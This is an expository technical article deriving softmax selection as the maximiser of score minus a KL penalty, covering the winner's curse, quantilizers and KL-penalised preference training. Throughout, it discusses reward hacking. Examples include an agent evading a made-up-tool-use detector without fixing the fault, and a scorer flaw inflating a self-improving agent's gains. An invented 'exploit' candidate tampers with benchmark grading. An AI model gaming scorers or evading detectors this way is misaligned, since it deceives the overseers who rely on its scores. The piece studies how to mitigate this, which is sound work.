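# Softmax selection over candidates as KL-regularized optimization

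## Choosing one candidate from many by an imperfect score

Softmax selection is a rule for choosing one item from many using only an imperfect score of their quality. A system draws candidates from a source that its designers trust, scores them, and picks one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the score. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution and statisticians as exponential tilting. It is useful in machine learning because it exactly maximises the average score minus a penalty for departing from the source. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the standard method of training language models on human preferences aims at the same solution. The main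 alternative to softmax selection is the quantile cutoff, which keeps a top-scoring fraction of the candidates and picks one of them without further regard to score. Both rules address a known fault in always taking the highest-scoring candidate.

A team building a question-answering system on a language model it cannot retrain can still change everything around the model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the instructions, the worked examples in the prompt, the text-generation settings and sometimes a whole program that calls the model among the parts of such a configuration. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) has a similar list: a system prompt, a rule for constructing feedback, a library of helper functions and the logic of iteration. A search program proposes many configurations and records the share of benchmark questions each one answers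 correctly, and the team then has to choose one to deploy.

Recent systems often deploy the top-scoring candidate. *GRAFT* (2026) evolves agent programs and returns the one in its final population with the highest score on a fixed validation set. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves an agent's prompt, tools, control loop and checks. It scores each candidate separately on functionality and security, and returns the one whose lower score is highest.

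The reference distribution, P, is the distribution of candidates before selection. For the team, these are the configurations its program proposes; for someone choosing among a language model's answers to a prompt, they are those answers. The selector assumes that P is reasonably safe, meaning that a random draw may be mediocre but will seldom do harm. The score r(x) is the number the selector can compute for candidate x, such as benchmark accuracy. The true value v(x) is what the selector actually wants, such as good service to future users. Selection by score turns P into a new distribution, Q, which gives each candidate's probability of being chosen.

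An exploit is a candidate that scores high because of a flaw in the scoring but has low true value. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a game-playing agent that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled one spot endlessly, collecting the same bonus. Searches over AI systems also find exploits. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), where coding agents modify their own code, one agent scored highly on a test for made-up tool use by evading the detector without fixing the underlying fault. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on a self-improving research agent, attributes the gains of eight of 39 runs that beat their parent, wholly or partly, to a scorer that the developers later had to fix.

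### Why the top score misleads

If you always choose the candidate with the highest score, its score will tend to overstate its value, even if the scoring has no exploitable flaw. Suppose that each score is unbiased, so that r(x) equals v(x) plus a random error that averages zero. A candidate chosen before the scores are seen will, on average, do as well as its score. But the top candidate ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be positive, so on average it does worse than its score. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses it for decisions in general.

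A short proof appears in Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the highest true value. Then

r(w) − v(w) ≥ r(w) − v(b) ≥ r(b) − v(b).

The left inequality holds because v(b) is at least v(w), and the right one because r(w) is at least r(b). The errors do not affect which candidate is b, so r(b) − v(b) averages zero. The winner's overstatement, r(w) − v(w), therefore averages zero or more.

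The average overstatement in the winner's score grows with the number of candidates. For equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two candidates, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a configuration that would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly scores 70 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best score among ten such configurations averages about 77, which is seven points too high. A test of 1,000 questions cuts the excess to roughly two percentage points. The overstatement is usually somewhat smaller for real candidates, because luck is less likely to change the ranking when true values differ widely, and because errors that all candidates share, such as those from facing the same easy questions, move every score together.

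Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model candidates that do differ. Let the scores of K candidates have standard deviation σ, leaving out any error that all of them share, and let h² be the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then σ · κ(K) in expectation, where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws: about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The lead splits into

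real advantage = h² · σ · κ(K), and overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ(K).

Under this model, the top scorer is still better than the average candidate whenever h² is above zero, but by less than its score suggests. The difference can be very large when the test is small. Hu and Tang picked the best of four rewritten instructions on 16 questions, then checked it on separate questions. Its real advantage was between 1% and 51% of the advantage measured on the first 16, depending on the model and task.

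In Hu and Tang's larger experiment, language models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds, always keeping a rewrite that scored better. The final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when selection used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. These gaps built up over several choices on the same questions. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published tool for optimising prompts, with 16 validation questions. On a question-classification task, GEPA's validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On school mathematics, they implied a gain of 6.2 points, but the program had become 0.9 points worse.

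Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each score towards its prior expectation, more strongly when the score is noisier. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get the necessary probabilities. If all candidates have the same prior and the same amount of noise, the correction shrinks the gaps between scores proportionally, so the same candidate wins but its estimated value is less optimistic.

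More test questions average out luck, but they don't help against exploits, because a candidate that defeats the scoring program will keep defeating it. Khalaf and colleagues describe how, when a selector picks the best-scoring answer from ever larger samples, the true value can first rise, because the score carries real information, and later fall, because the sample increasingly contains answers whose scores are too high. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents one response, a system in which a separate agent reads each candidate's code and bars suspected cheats from further selection. This works as far as the agent's judgement is reliable. Softmax selection and the quantile cutoff instead use the score as it is and limit how far it can shift the choice away from P.

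### The rules

The maximum rule takes the highest score among all available candidates:

choice = arg max r(x).

"Arg max" means the candidate at which the score is largest. P plays no part, except that a candidate must exist to win.

Best-of-n brings P back in. The selector draws n candidates independently from P and takes the best of those:

choice = arg max of r(X₁), …, r(Xₙ), with X₁, …, Xₙ drawn from P.

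With n = 1 this is a plain draw from P. A larger n gives the score more influence, and for very large n the selected candidate's score approaches the maximum.

Softmax selection gives every candidate some chance and lets the score tilt the odds:

Q(x) = P(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ P(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

The sum Z runs over all candidates y and makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature λ sets how strongly scores affect the selection. If one candidate scores λ points higher than another, its odds relative to the other are e (about 2.72) times what they are under P. A high temperature leaves Q close to P, and a temperature near zero puts almost all probability on the highest-scoring candidate. Many authors prefer the inverse temperature β = 1/λ, which is large when selection is sharp. Notation varies, and in the paper by Khalaf and colleagues λ is the inverse temperature.

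Nobody can compute Z when the candidates are, say, all possible answers of a language model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) offers a workable version, soft best-of-n. The selector draws n candidates from P, as in best-of-n, and then picks the i-th with probability

exp(r(Xᵢ)/λ) / [exp(r(X₁)/λ) + … + exp(r(Xₙ)/λ)].

P no longer appears in the formula because the candidates are already drawn from it. As n grows, the outcome approaches exact softmax selection. Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of weights to a fixed shortlist of configurations, which is softmax selection with P uniform over the shortlist. Their scores lie between 0 and 1 and they set the temperature to 1, so selection favors high scores only weakly, and the best configuration is at most 2.72 times as likely to be chosen as the worst.

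The quantile cutoff ranks candidates by score and samples from P restricted to the top fraction q:

Q(x) = P(x)/q if x ranks inside the top fraction q, and 0 if it ranks below.

A candidate that straddles the boundary receives whatever probability is left over, and Carey allows any order among ties. Setting q = 1 gives back P, and letting q shrink towards zero gives the maximum. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule and called this type of selector a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper*, illustrates P with actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It also gives the rule's guarantee that sampling from the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times that of sampling from P. Above the boundary the score has no further effect, so a candidate that barely qualifies keeps the same odds relative to the top scorer as it had under P, whereas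 softmax selection still favours the higher score.

### KL divergence

To compare the rules one needs a measure of how far each moves Q away from P. The basic quantity is the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which selection multiplies a candidate's probability. Under a cutoff with q = 0.1, for instance, no candidate's ratio exceeds 10. KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio and averages it over the candidates that the selector ends up choosing:

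KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log(Q(x)/P(x)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that P produces ordinary candidates 90% of the time and unusual ones 10% of the time, and that selection makes them equally likely. The density ratios are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, with logarithms −0.588 and 1.609. Hence

KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 · (−0.588) + 0.5 · 1.609 = 0.511 nats.

Single terms can be negative, as the first one is, but the total is never negative and is zero only when Q and P are identical. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a candidate that has zero probability under P. The order of the arguments also matters. In the same example, averaging log(P/Q) under P gives 0.368.

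Because KL divergence averages the log ratio under Q, a large ratio on a rare candidate can add little to it. If selection raises a candidate's probability from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, its ratio is 100, but its term in the sum is only 0.01 · log 100 = 0.046 nats. A limit on the largest ratio would apply to the full factor of 100. This is why softmax selection and the cutoff differ. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, places the two rules in one family, with softmax selection as the best response to a penalty on the average log ratio and the cutoff as the best response to a penalty on the largest one.

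### A running example

A small invented source of candidates makes it possible to compare the rules in numbers. It produces four types.

| Type | Probability under P | Score r | In truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 50% | 0 | poor |
| Fair | 40% | 1 | fair |
| Good | 9.9% | 2 | good |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 5 | harmful |

The score correctly ranks candidates of the first three types. The fourth type might be a configuration that tampers with the benchmark's grading and would do damage in use. The scores contain no random error, so retesting such an exploit returns 5 every time. The example therefore isolates the problem that larger test sets cannot solve.

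The mean score under P is

0.5 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 + 0.099 · 2 + 0.001 · 5 = 0.603.

Exploits contribute 0.005 of that, less than one percent. They are also easy to miss, since someone who examined 200 candidates drawn from P would have an 82% chance of seeing none.

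## Why softmax selection maximises score minus a KL penalty

Softmax selection is the exact solution of the following problem: find the selection distribution Q that makes

E_Q[r] − λ · KL(Q‖P)

as large as possible. E_Q[r] is the average score of the selected candidate, and λ sets the price of departing from the reference distribution: each nat of divergence costs λ points of score. Q may be any probability distribution over the candidates. Exactly one distribution attains the maximum, and it is softmax selection at temperature λ:

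Q*(x) = P(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one.

For the invented source of candidates, with λ = 1, four ways of selecting compare as follows.

| Selection | Poor | Fair | Good | Exploit | Mean score | KL (nats) | Score minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P unchanged | 50% | 40% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.603 | 0 | 0.603 |
| All types equally likely | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.000 | 1.321 | 0.679 |
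| Always an exploit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.000 | 6.908 | −1.908 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 20.3% | 44.1% | 29.6% | 6.0% | 1.334 | 0.431 | 0.903 |

Always choosing an exploit earns the top score, but the penalty for turning a one-in-a-thousand event into a certainty is larger than the gain.

### The proof

The idea is to rewrite the objective so that Q appears in only one term. Start by taking the logarithm of the formula for Q*:

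log Q*(x) = log P(x) + r(x)/λ − log Z.

Solve this for the score:

r(x) = λ log Z + λ log(Q*(x)/P(x)).

Now average both sides over Q. The term λ log Z is a constant, so it stays as it is:

E_Q[r] = λ log Z + λ Σ Q(x) log(Q*(x)/P(x)).

Finally, subtract λ KL(Q‖P), which is λ Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)). P cancels inside the logarithms, leaving

E_Q[r] − λ KL(Q‖P) = λ log Z − λ KL(Q‖Q*).

Only the last term on the right depends on Q. Since KL(Q‖Q*) is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, Q* is the unique maximiser. A distribution that selects candidates to which P gives zero probability has infinite divergence from P, so it cannot be optimal.

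The proof relies on KL divergence never being negative, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. It follows from log t ≤ t − 1, which holds with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = Q*(x)/Q(x) and averaging over Q gives

−KL(Q‖Q*) = Σ Q(x) log(Q*(x)/Q(x)) ≤ Σ Q*(x) − Σ Q(x) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the candidates that Q can select.

*Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017), a pure mathematics paper, contains essentially this proof for bounded scores. In *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), Cohen, Zhang and colleagues write the same identity in reinforcement learning notation. They call the equation remarkable and say they had not found it in their field's literature.

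The maximum value of the objective is λ log Z, which is 0.903 in the example. It can't be lower than the mean score under P, because leaving P unchanged is allowed, and it can't exceed the highest score. The identity also shows that any other distribution Q falls short of the maximum by exactly λ KL(Q‖Q*). In the example, leaving P unchanged loses 0.300 points, and making all types equally likely loses 0.224.

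A more common proof uses calculus. *EXACT* (2026), which adapts a language model's answers to individual users, maximises the objective with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The resulting condition is that

r(x) − λ log(Q(x)/P(x))

must be the same for every candidate. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a candidate where this quantity is low to one where it is high would improve the objective. This explains the exponential. The charge for favouring a candidate grows only with the logarithm of its density ratio, so the ratio has to grow exponentially with the score before the charge offsets the extra points.

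### A fixed budget for divergence

A designer may find it more natural to limit the divergence than to price it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* poses the problem in this form: maximise E_Q[r] subject to KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε, where ε is the budget in nats. The solution is again softmax selection. Suppose that at some temperature λ it uses up the budget exactly. For any Q within the budget, the identity then implies

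E_Q[r] ≤ λ log Z + λ KL(Q‖P) ≤ λ log Z + λε,

and the right-hand side is the mean score of Q*. So in the example, no selection rule of any kind that stays within 0.431 nats of P can have a mean score above 1.334.

In this version λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, so increasing the budget by 0.01 nats raises the best attainable mean score by about 0.01λ points. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, add the condition that the budget must bind. In the example it stops binding at 6.91 nats, the KL divergence incurred by always choosing an exploit. With a larger budget, the designer can get the top score every time, and no positive temperature corresponds to the solution.

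A related problem is to find the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from P that achieves a required mean score. The solutions belong to the same family of distributions. Information theorists call this an information projection, a concept developed by Imre Csiszár, because it finds the distribution nearest to P among those that meet the requirement.

### Where the result comes from

The theorem is much older than its use in machine learning. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* describes it as essentially J. Willard Gibbs' principle from the foundations of statistical physics, and traces rigorous treatments at least to Kullback's work in information theory and Sanov's on the probabilities of rare events. In the physical version, the score is negative energy, and −λ log Z is the free energy, which a system at a fixed temperature minimises.

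Probabilists usually call the formula for the optimal value the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) cites a 1975 paper by Donsker and Varadhan for it. Economists use the same mathematics with the sign reversed. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) connects it to Hansen and Sargent's model of a decision maker who does not fully trust a probability estimate. The decision maker evaluates each plan as if an adversary could replace the estimate with a less favourable one, subject to a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. The adversary's best reply tilts the estimate exponentially towards the bad outcomes.

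### KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually first fit a reward model, which predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a high reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that people had widely used this penalty without understanding why it was there.

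Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for Q* has the same structure, with P as the prior, exp(r(x)/λ) as the likelihood and Q* as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues assume that scores are never positive, so that exp(r(x)/λ) is never above 1 and can be a probability. Any scores with a maximum can be made to satisfy this assumption by subtracting the maximum from every score, which leaves Q* unchanged. In their example, the score is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, so at λ = 1, Q* is the original model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

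Cohen and colleagues apply this interpretation to programming problems, scoring a program 0 if it passes all tests and −1 if it fails. At λ = 0.1, a failing program's weight relative to a passing one falls by a factor of about 22,000. Q* is therefore close to P restricted to the passing programs, and it preserves their relative probabilities. Without the KL penalty, a distribution that always returns the same passing program would also be optimal.

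By the identity, maximising score minus penalty is the same as minimising KL(Q‖Q*). Training therefore searches for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the model can represent, which statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty is an essential part of the objective. Without it, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. That argument is about preserving variety, so it matters less to a team that needs only one configuration and uses a penalty because it trusts P more than the score.

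The Bayesian reading is algebraically exact, but whether exp(r/λ) counts as evidence depends on where the score comes from. A log probability from a well-calibrated classifier qualifies, but a benchmark accuracy divided by an arbitrary temperature is not the likelihood of any observed event. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the more careful terms "generalized Bayes update" and "pseudo-likelihood". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as λ and doesn't explain an experimental finding that mean reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

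### Optimal for the score

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways such a system can fail. The target distribution may not express what people want, or the system may approximate the target badly. The theorem identifies the target for a given score, but it doesn't show that the score is good, because the proof works for every function r, including one that rewards cheating.

Suppose that an exploit in the running example has a true value of −10, while the true value of every other type equals its score. Going from P to the softmax distribution Q* at λ = 1 raises the mean score from 0.603 to 1.334 but lowers the mean true value from 0.588 to 0.432. Removing the exploits from Q* and rescaling the other probabilities raises the mean true value to 1.100 and reduces score minus penalty by only 0.062. So the distribution that maximises score minus penalty can be far worse for the user than another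 that does almost as well on that measure.

A version of the theorem holds for the true value. If the selector could compute v, the best distribution Q_v would be P(x) exp(v(x)/λ), rescaled to sum to one. Applying the identity with v in place of r shows that softmax selection on the score falls short of the best true value minus penalty by exactly λ KL(Q*‖Q_v). This loss is zero if the score and true value differ by a constant. It is small if they differ only on candidates that Q* rarely selects, provided the differences are not too large.

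The KL penalty can also make the score more reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that the penalty keeps a language model near the region where developers trained its reward model. Scores are more likely to be accurate there. But the penalty still allows a large increase in the probability of a rare candidate whose score is wrong.

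### Conditions

Z must be finite, as it always is for a finite list of candidates. With infinitely many candidates and unbounded scores, Z can be infinite, and then the objective has no maximum. This case matters for heavy-tailed scores. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* adds that even when Z is finite, the mean absolute score under Q* must be finite too. For example, suppose the possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and P gives score n a probability proportional to exp(−n)/n². At λ = 1, Z is finite, but Q* gives score n a probability proportional to 1/n², so its mean score is infinite. Other distributions can bring the objective arbitrarily close to λ log Z, but none reaches it.

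P must give the good candidates nonzero probability. Softmax selection multiplies the probabilities in P, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there at every temperature, however high its score. *Information on trajectories* (2026) proves, for a general version of the formula, that an optimal distribution never selects anything of zero weight. If a team's search program never proposes the right configuration, no selection method can make up for it. Very small probabilities are also a serious handicap. If all other candidates have the same score, a one-in-a-million candidate needs a lead of 13.8λ points to have an even chance of selection.

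Q must also be free to be any distribution over the candidates. If a rule in the example had to select the same type every time, the best it could do at λ = 1 would be to always select a fair candidate. Its objective would be 0.084, which is worse than leaving P unchanged. The identity shows that the best member of a restricted set is still the one with the smallest KL(Q‖Q*), which here means always selecting the type with the highest probability under Q*. Deploying a single configuration drawn from Q* still meets the condition, because Q describes the random draw, and the draw can follow any distribution.

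A trained language model may be unable to represent the posterior, as Korbak and colleagues note, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* adds that widely used training algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective. Soft best-of-n avoids both problems by selecting at run time, but it also only approximates Q* because it samples from a finite pool of draws.

### Uniform P and duplicated candidates

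Sometimes there is no reference distribution, only a list of N candidates. Treating them alike amounts to giving each a probability of 1/N. The divergence then becomes

KL(Q‖P) = log N − H(Q), where H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how evenly Q spreads its probability. Since log N is constant, maximising score minus penalty is the same as maximising E_Q[r] + λH(Q), so the penalty for moving away from P is equivalent to a bonus for higher entropy. Many reinforcement-learning methods use this objective. Its solution is the softmax formula, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(x)/λ).

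A uniform P is still a choice, and it can affect the result more than the temperature does. In the running example, softmax selection at λ = 1 picks an exploit 6% of the time. If a designer listed the four types and treated them as equally likely beforehand, softmax selection with the same scores and temperature would pick an exploit 93% of the time. The original P gave exploits a low probability because they were rare, and a uniform P discards that information.

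A uniform P also makes the result depend on how the candidates are listed. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally scored answers, ten of them paraphrases of one another. Softmax selection gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the one different answer about 9%. If the paraphrases were a single entry, each answer would get 50%. In general, listing a candidate k times has the same effect as adding λ log k to its score, so at λ = 1, listing it ten times is equivalent to adding 2.3 points.

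Duplicates are common in searches that work by editing earlier candidates. If a program proposes 40 cosmetic variants of one design and a single version of another, softmax selection over the list favours the first design by 40 to 1 before accounting for scores.

The KL form lets us correct for this by splitting a design's probability under P among its versions. If a design has probability p and appears in k versions with the same score, each version should get p/k. Their total weight is then k · (p/k) · exp(r/λ) = p · exp(r/λ), the same as for a single entry. Drawing the candidates from P makes this correction automatically, because the design's expected share of the draws is p. But if P includes the program's tendency to repeat certain designs, the draws reproduce the distortion. Removing it then requires choosing a different P and deciding which candidates count as versions of the same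 design.

### Deriving softmax from axioms

The optimisation theorem assumes the KL penalty. Pitis instead derives softmax selection from conditions that a reasonable random choice might satisfy. The central condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio between two candidates' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, regardless of the other candidates. Another condition, monotonicity, requires that candidates with higher scores have higher probabilities.

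With at least three candidates, these conditions are enough to force the exponential form. Write ψ(d) for the probability ratio of two candidates whose scores differ by d. For candidates a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. Hence

ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂),

and the only increasing functions with this property are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. This part of the argument goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. With only two candidates there is no such consistency requirement, and any suitable increasing function of the score difference would do.

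Pitis then derives the entropy bonus from axioms about the value of having a list to choose from. The main axiom requires a candidate's probability to depend only on how much that value would fall if the candidate were removed. Together with a monotonicity condition, it makes the value of the list λ log Σ exp(r(x)/λ), which is the maximum, over distributions on the list, of mean score plus λ times entropy. Removing a candidate with probability q then lowers the value by −λ log(1 − q), or 0.69λ for a candidate chosen half the time. Pitis concedes that the main axiom is a strong assumption and that the result depends heavily on it. It is harder to defend than IIA for probabilities, since it assumes that being able to choose is valuable in itself.

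IIA is useful mainly because adding or removing candidates does not change the relative odds of the others. Many other rules lack this property. For example, ε-greedy picks the top scorer most of the time and otherwise picks at random, so adding a new top scorer makes the previous one no more likely to be picked than the worst candidate.

IIA fails when candidates resemble one another. In the classic example, a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. When a blue bus joins the route, IIA requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, so if the traveller doesn't care about colour, the car's share drops from a half to a third. Most people would expect it to stay at a half, with the two buses splitting the rest. Pitis's ten paraphrases pose the same problem, which affects any rule that satisfies IIA and treats every entry separately.

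Pitis recommends a nested logit model, which sorts similar candidates into groups, then uses softmax to select a group and again to select a candidate within it. With the same temperature at both levels, the ten paraphrases still receive 91% of the probability. If the temperature within groups is half that between groups, their share falls to 76%, and it approaches 50% only as the temperature within groups approaches zero. The method also needs someone to define the groups, much as the correction through P does.

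The proof covers the entropy form, where P is uniform. For a general P, Pitis only sketches the corresponding axiom, under which

log(Q(a)/Q(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/λ + log(P(a)/P(b)).

This restates the softmax formula, so it describes the rule more than it justifies it, and the axioms don't determine the choice of P.

The temperature λ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score and λ by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Pitis regards claims about the right temperature as meaningless without a fixed scale. For example, at λ = 1, a configuration that is ten percentage points more accurate than another gets about 1.1 times the odds if the benchmark reports accuracy as a fraction, but about 22,000 times the odds if it reports accuracy as a percentage.

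## What the temperature does to score and divergence

For a fixed scale of scores, the temperature λ determines how much softmax selection raises the mean score and how far it moves the distribution from P. The formulas are simplest in terms of the inverse temperature β = 1/λ. Raising β never lowers the mean score or the KL divergence, and how fast each grows depends on the variance of the score among the selected candidates.

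### Two rates of change

Write the logarithm of Z as a function of β:

ψ(β) = log Σ P(x) · exp(βr(x)).

Differentiating once brings a factor r(x) into each term of the sum, and dividing by Z turns the weights into probabilities under Q. The result is the mean score after selection. Differentiating again gives the variance:

ψ′(β) = E_Q[r], and ψ″(β) = E_Q[r²] − (E_Q[r])² = Var_Q(r).

The mean score therefore changes at the rate

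dE_Q[r]/dβ = Var_Q(r).

For the divergence, note that the log density ratio log(Q(x)/P(x)) equals βr(x) − ψ(β). Its average under Q is KL(Q‖P) = βψ′(β) − ψ(β). In the derivative of this expression, ψ′ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

dKL/dβ = β · Var_Q(r).

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers, proves both formulas for bounded scores. Both use the variance under Q, so it changes with β.

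The same calculation works for the average of any other quantity f(x), which changes at the rate Cov_Q(f, r), its covariance with the score. If f is 1 for a particular candidate and 0 for all others, the formula becomes

dQ(x)/dβ = Q(x) · (r(x) − E_Q[r]).

So a candidate gains probability while its score is above the current mean and loses probability once the mean exceeds its score. If f is the true value, the formula shows that sharper selection helps only while score and true value covary positively among the candidates being selected. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies a covariance formula of this kind to a region of hard cases. A lower β slows the flow of probability into the region, but it can't guarantee that the flow reverses without information correlated with the region.

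### The running example at several temperatures

For the four types of candidate, softmax selection gives the following results.

| β | λ | Poor | Fair | Good | Exploit | Mean score | Variance | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ∞ | 50% | 40% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 34.7% | 45.8% | 18.7% | 0.8% | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 20.3% | 44.1% | 29.6% | 6.0% | 1.33 | 1.35 | 0.43 |
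| 1.5 | 0.67 | 8.2% | 29.4% | 32.7% | 29.7% | 2.43 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 9.6% | 17.5% | 71.3% | 4.01 | 2.53 | 4.59 |
| 3 | 0.33 | <0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.5% | 4.95 | 0.15 | 6.75 |

Between β = 1 and β = 2, the mean score triples and the divergence grows more than tenfold. Exploits cause nearly all of both increases. Without them, the mean score would rise from 1.10 to 1.55.

The change looks sudden because the odds of choosing an exploit over a good candidate grow exponentially with β. An exploit scores three points more than a good candidate, so each unit of β multiplies these odds by e³, or about 20. The odds are 1 to 99 under P, about 1 to 5 at β = 1, and about 4 to 1 at β = 2. They are even at β = log(99)/3 = 1.53. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, uses the same odds formula to explain reward hacking. When the score ranks two candidates in the wrong order,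 the formula favours the worse one.

The variance column shows the selected scores spreading out as exploits become more common, and a larger variance makes the mean rise faster. The variance peaks at about 3.4 near β = 1.7, then falls because most selected candidates are exploits with the same score. Good candidates gain probability until the mean score reaches 2, at β = 1.35, and lose it afterwards.

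If exploits again have a true value of −10, the mean true value peaks at 0.75 near β = 0.6. By β = 1 it has fallen below its starting level, and at β = 2 it is −6.69. The mean score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this fall.

### The frontier of score against divergence

Dividing the first rate of change by the second removes the variance:

dE_Q[r]/dKL = Var_Q(r) / (β · Var_Q(r)) = 1/β = λ.

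If we plot the mean score against the divergence for every temperature, the curve is the frontier, since softmax selection has the highest possible mean score for its divergence. The slope at each point is the temperature, as expected from λ's role as the multiplier of a divergence budget. The curve flattens as the divergence grows.

The table is consistent with this. From β = 1 to β = 2, the mean score rises by 2.68 points and the divergence by 4.16 nats. That is 0.64 points per nat, which lies between the two temperatures, 1 and 0.5. The frontier therefore has no kink where exploits take over. A plot of score against KL would show only a smooth curve with gently diminishing returns, but the change is easy to see in the table, which runs in steps of β.

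There is also an exact formula for the total gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that

E_Q[r] − E_P[r] = λ · [KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q)].

The average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) = βr(x) − ψ(β) is KL(Q‖P) under Q and −KL(P‖Q) under P. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels ψ(β), so KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) equals β times the gain in average score. In the example at λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.431 and 0.300, which sum to the gain of 0.731.

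The gain also equals the covariance, under P, between the score and the density ratio, so one can estimate the whole frontier from scored draws from P before training or selecting anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a one-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model trained to respond safely. The estimates typically stabilized with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, but more slowly at low temperatures. Rare candidates make estimation difficult. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the estimated mean score at β = 2 would be about 1.55 instead of 4.01.

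Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared practical methods with the frontier. Best-of-n stayed close to it for n between 1 and 10,000, while two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, raised the score much less at the same divergence. But *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example in which best-of-n stays clearly below the frontier until n is about 50. The example has three candidates, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Reward models give much finer-grained scores than these, which may explain the difference.

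### The square-root law

When β is small, the variance has hardly moved from σ², its value under P. The gain is then about βσ², and the divergence is about β²σ²/2. Eliminating β gives

gain ≈ σ · √(2 KL).

The gain is thus proportional to β but only to the square root of the divergence. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) draws the same distinction for a decision maker facing an adversary. The gain per nat is therefore largest near P. A divergence of 0.01 nats raises the mean score by 0.14 standard deviations, while a divergence of 1 nat, a hundred times as large, raises it by only ten times as much.

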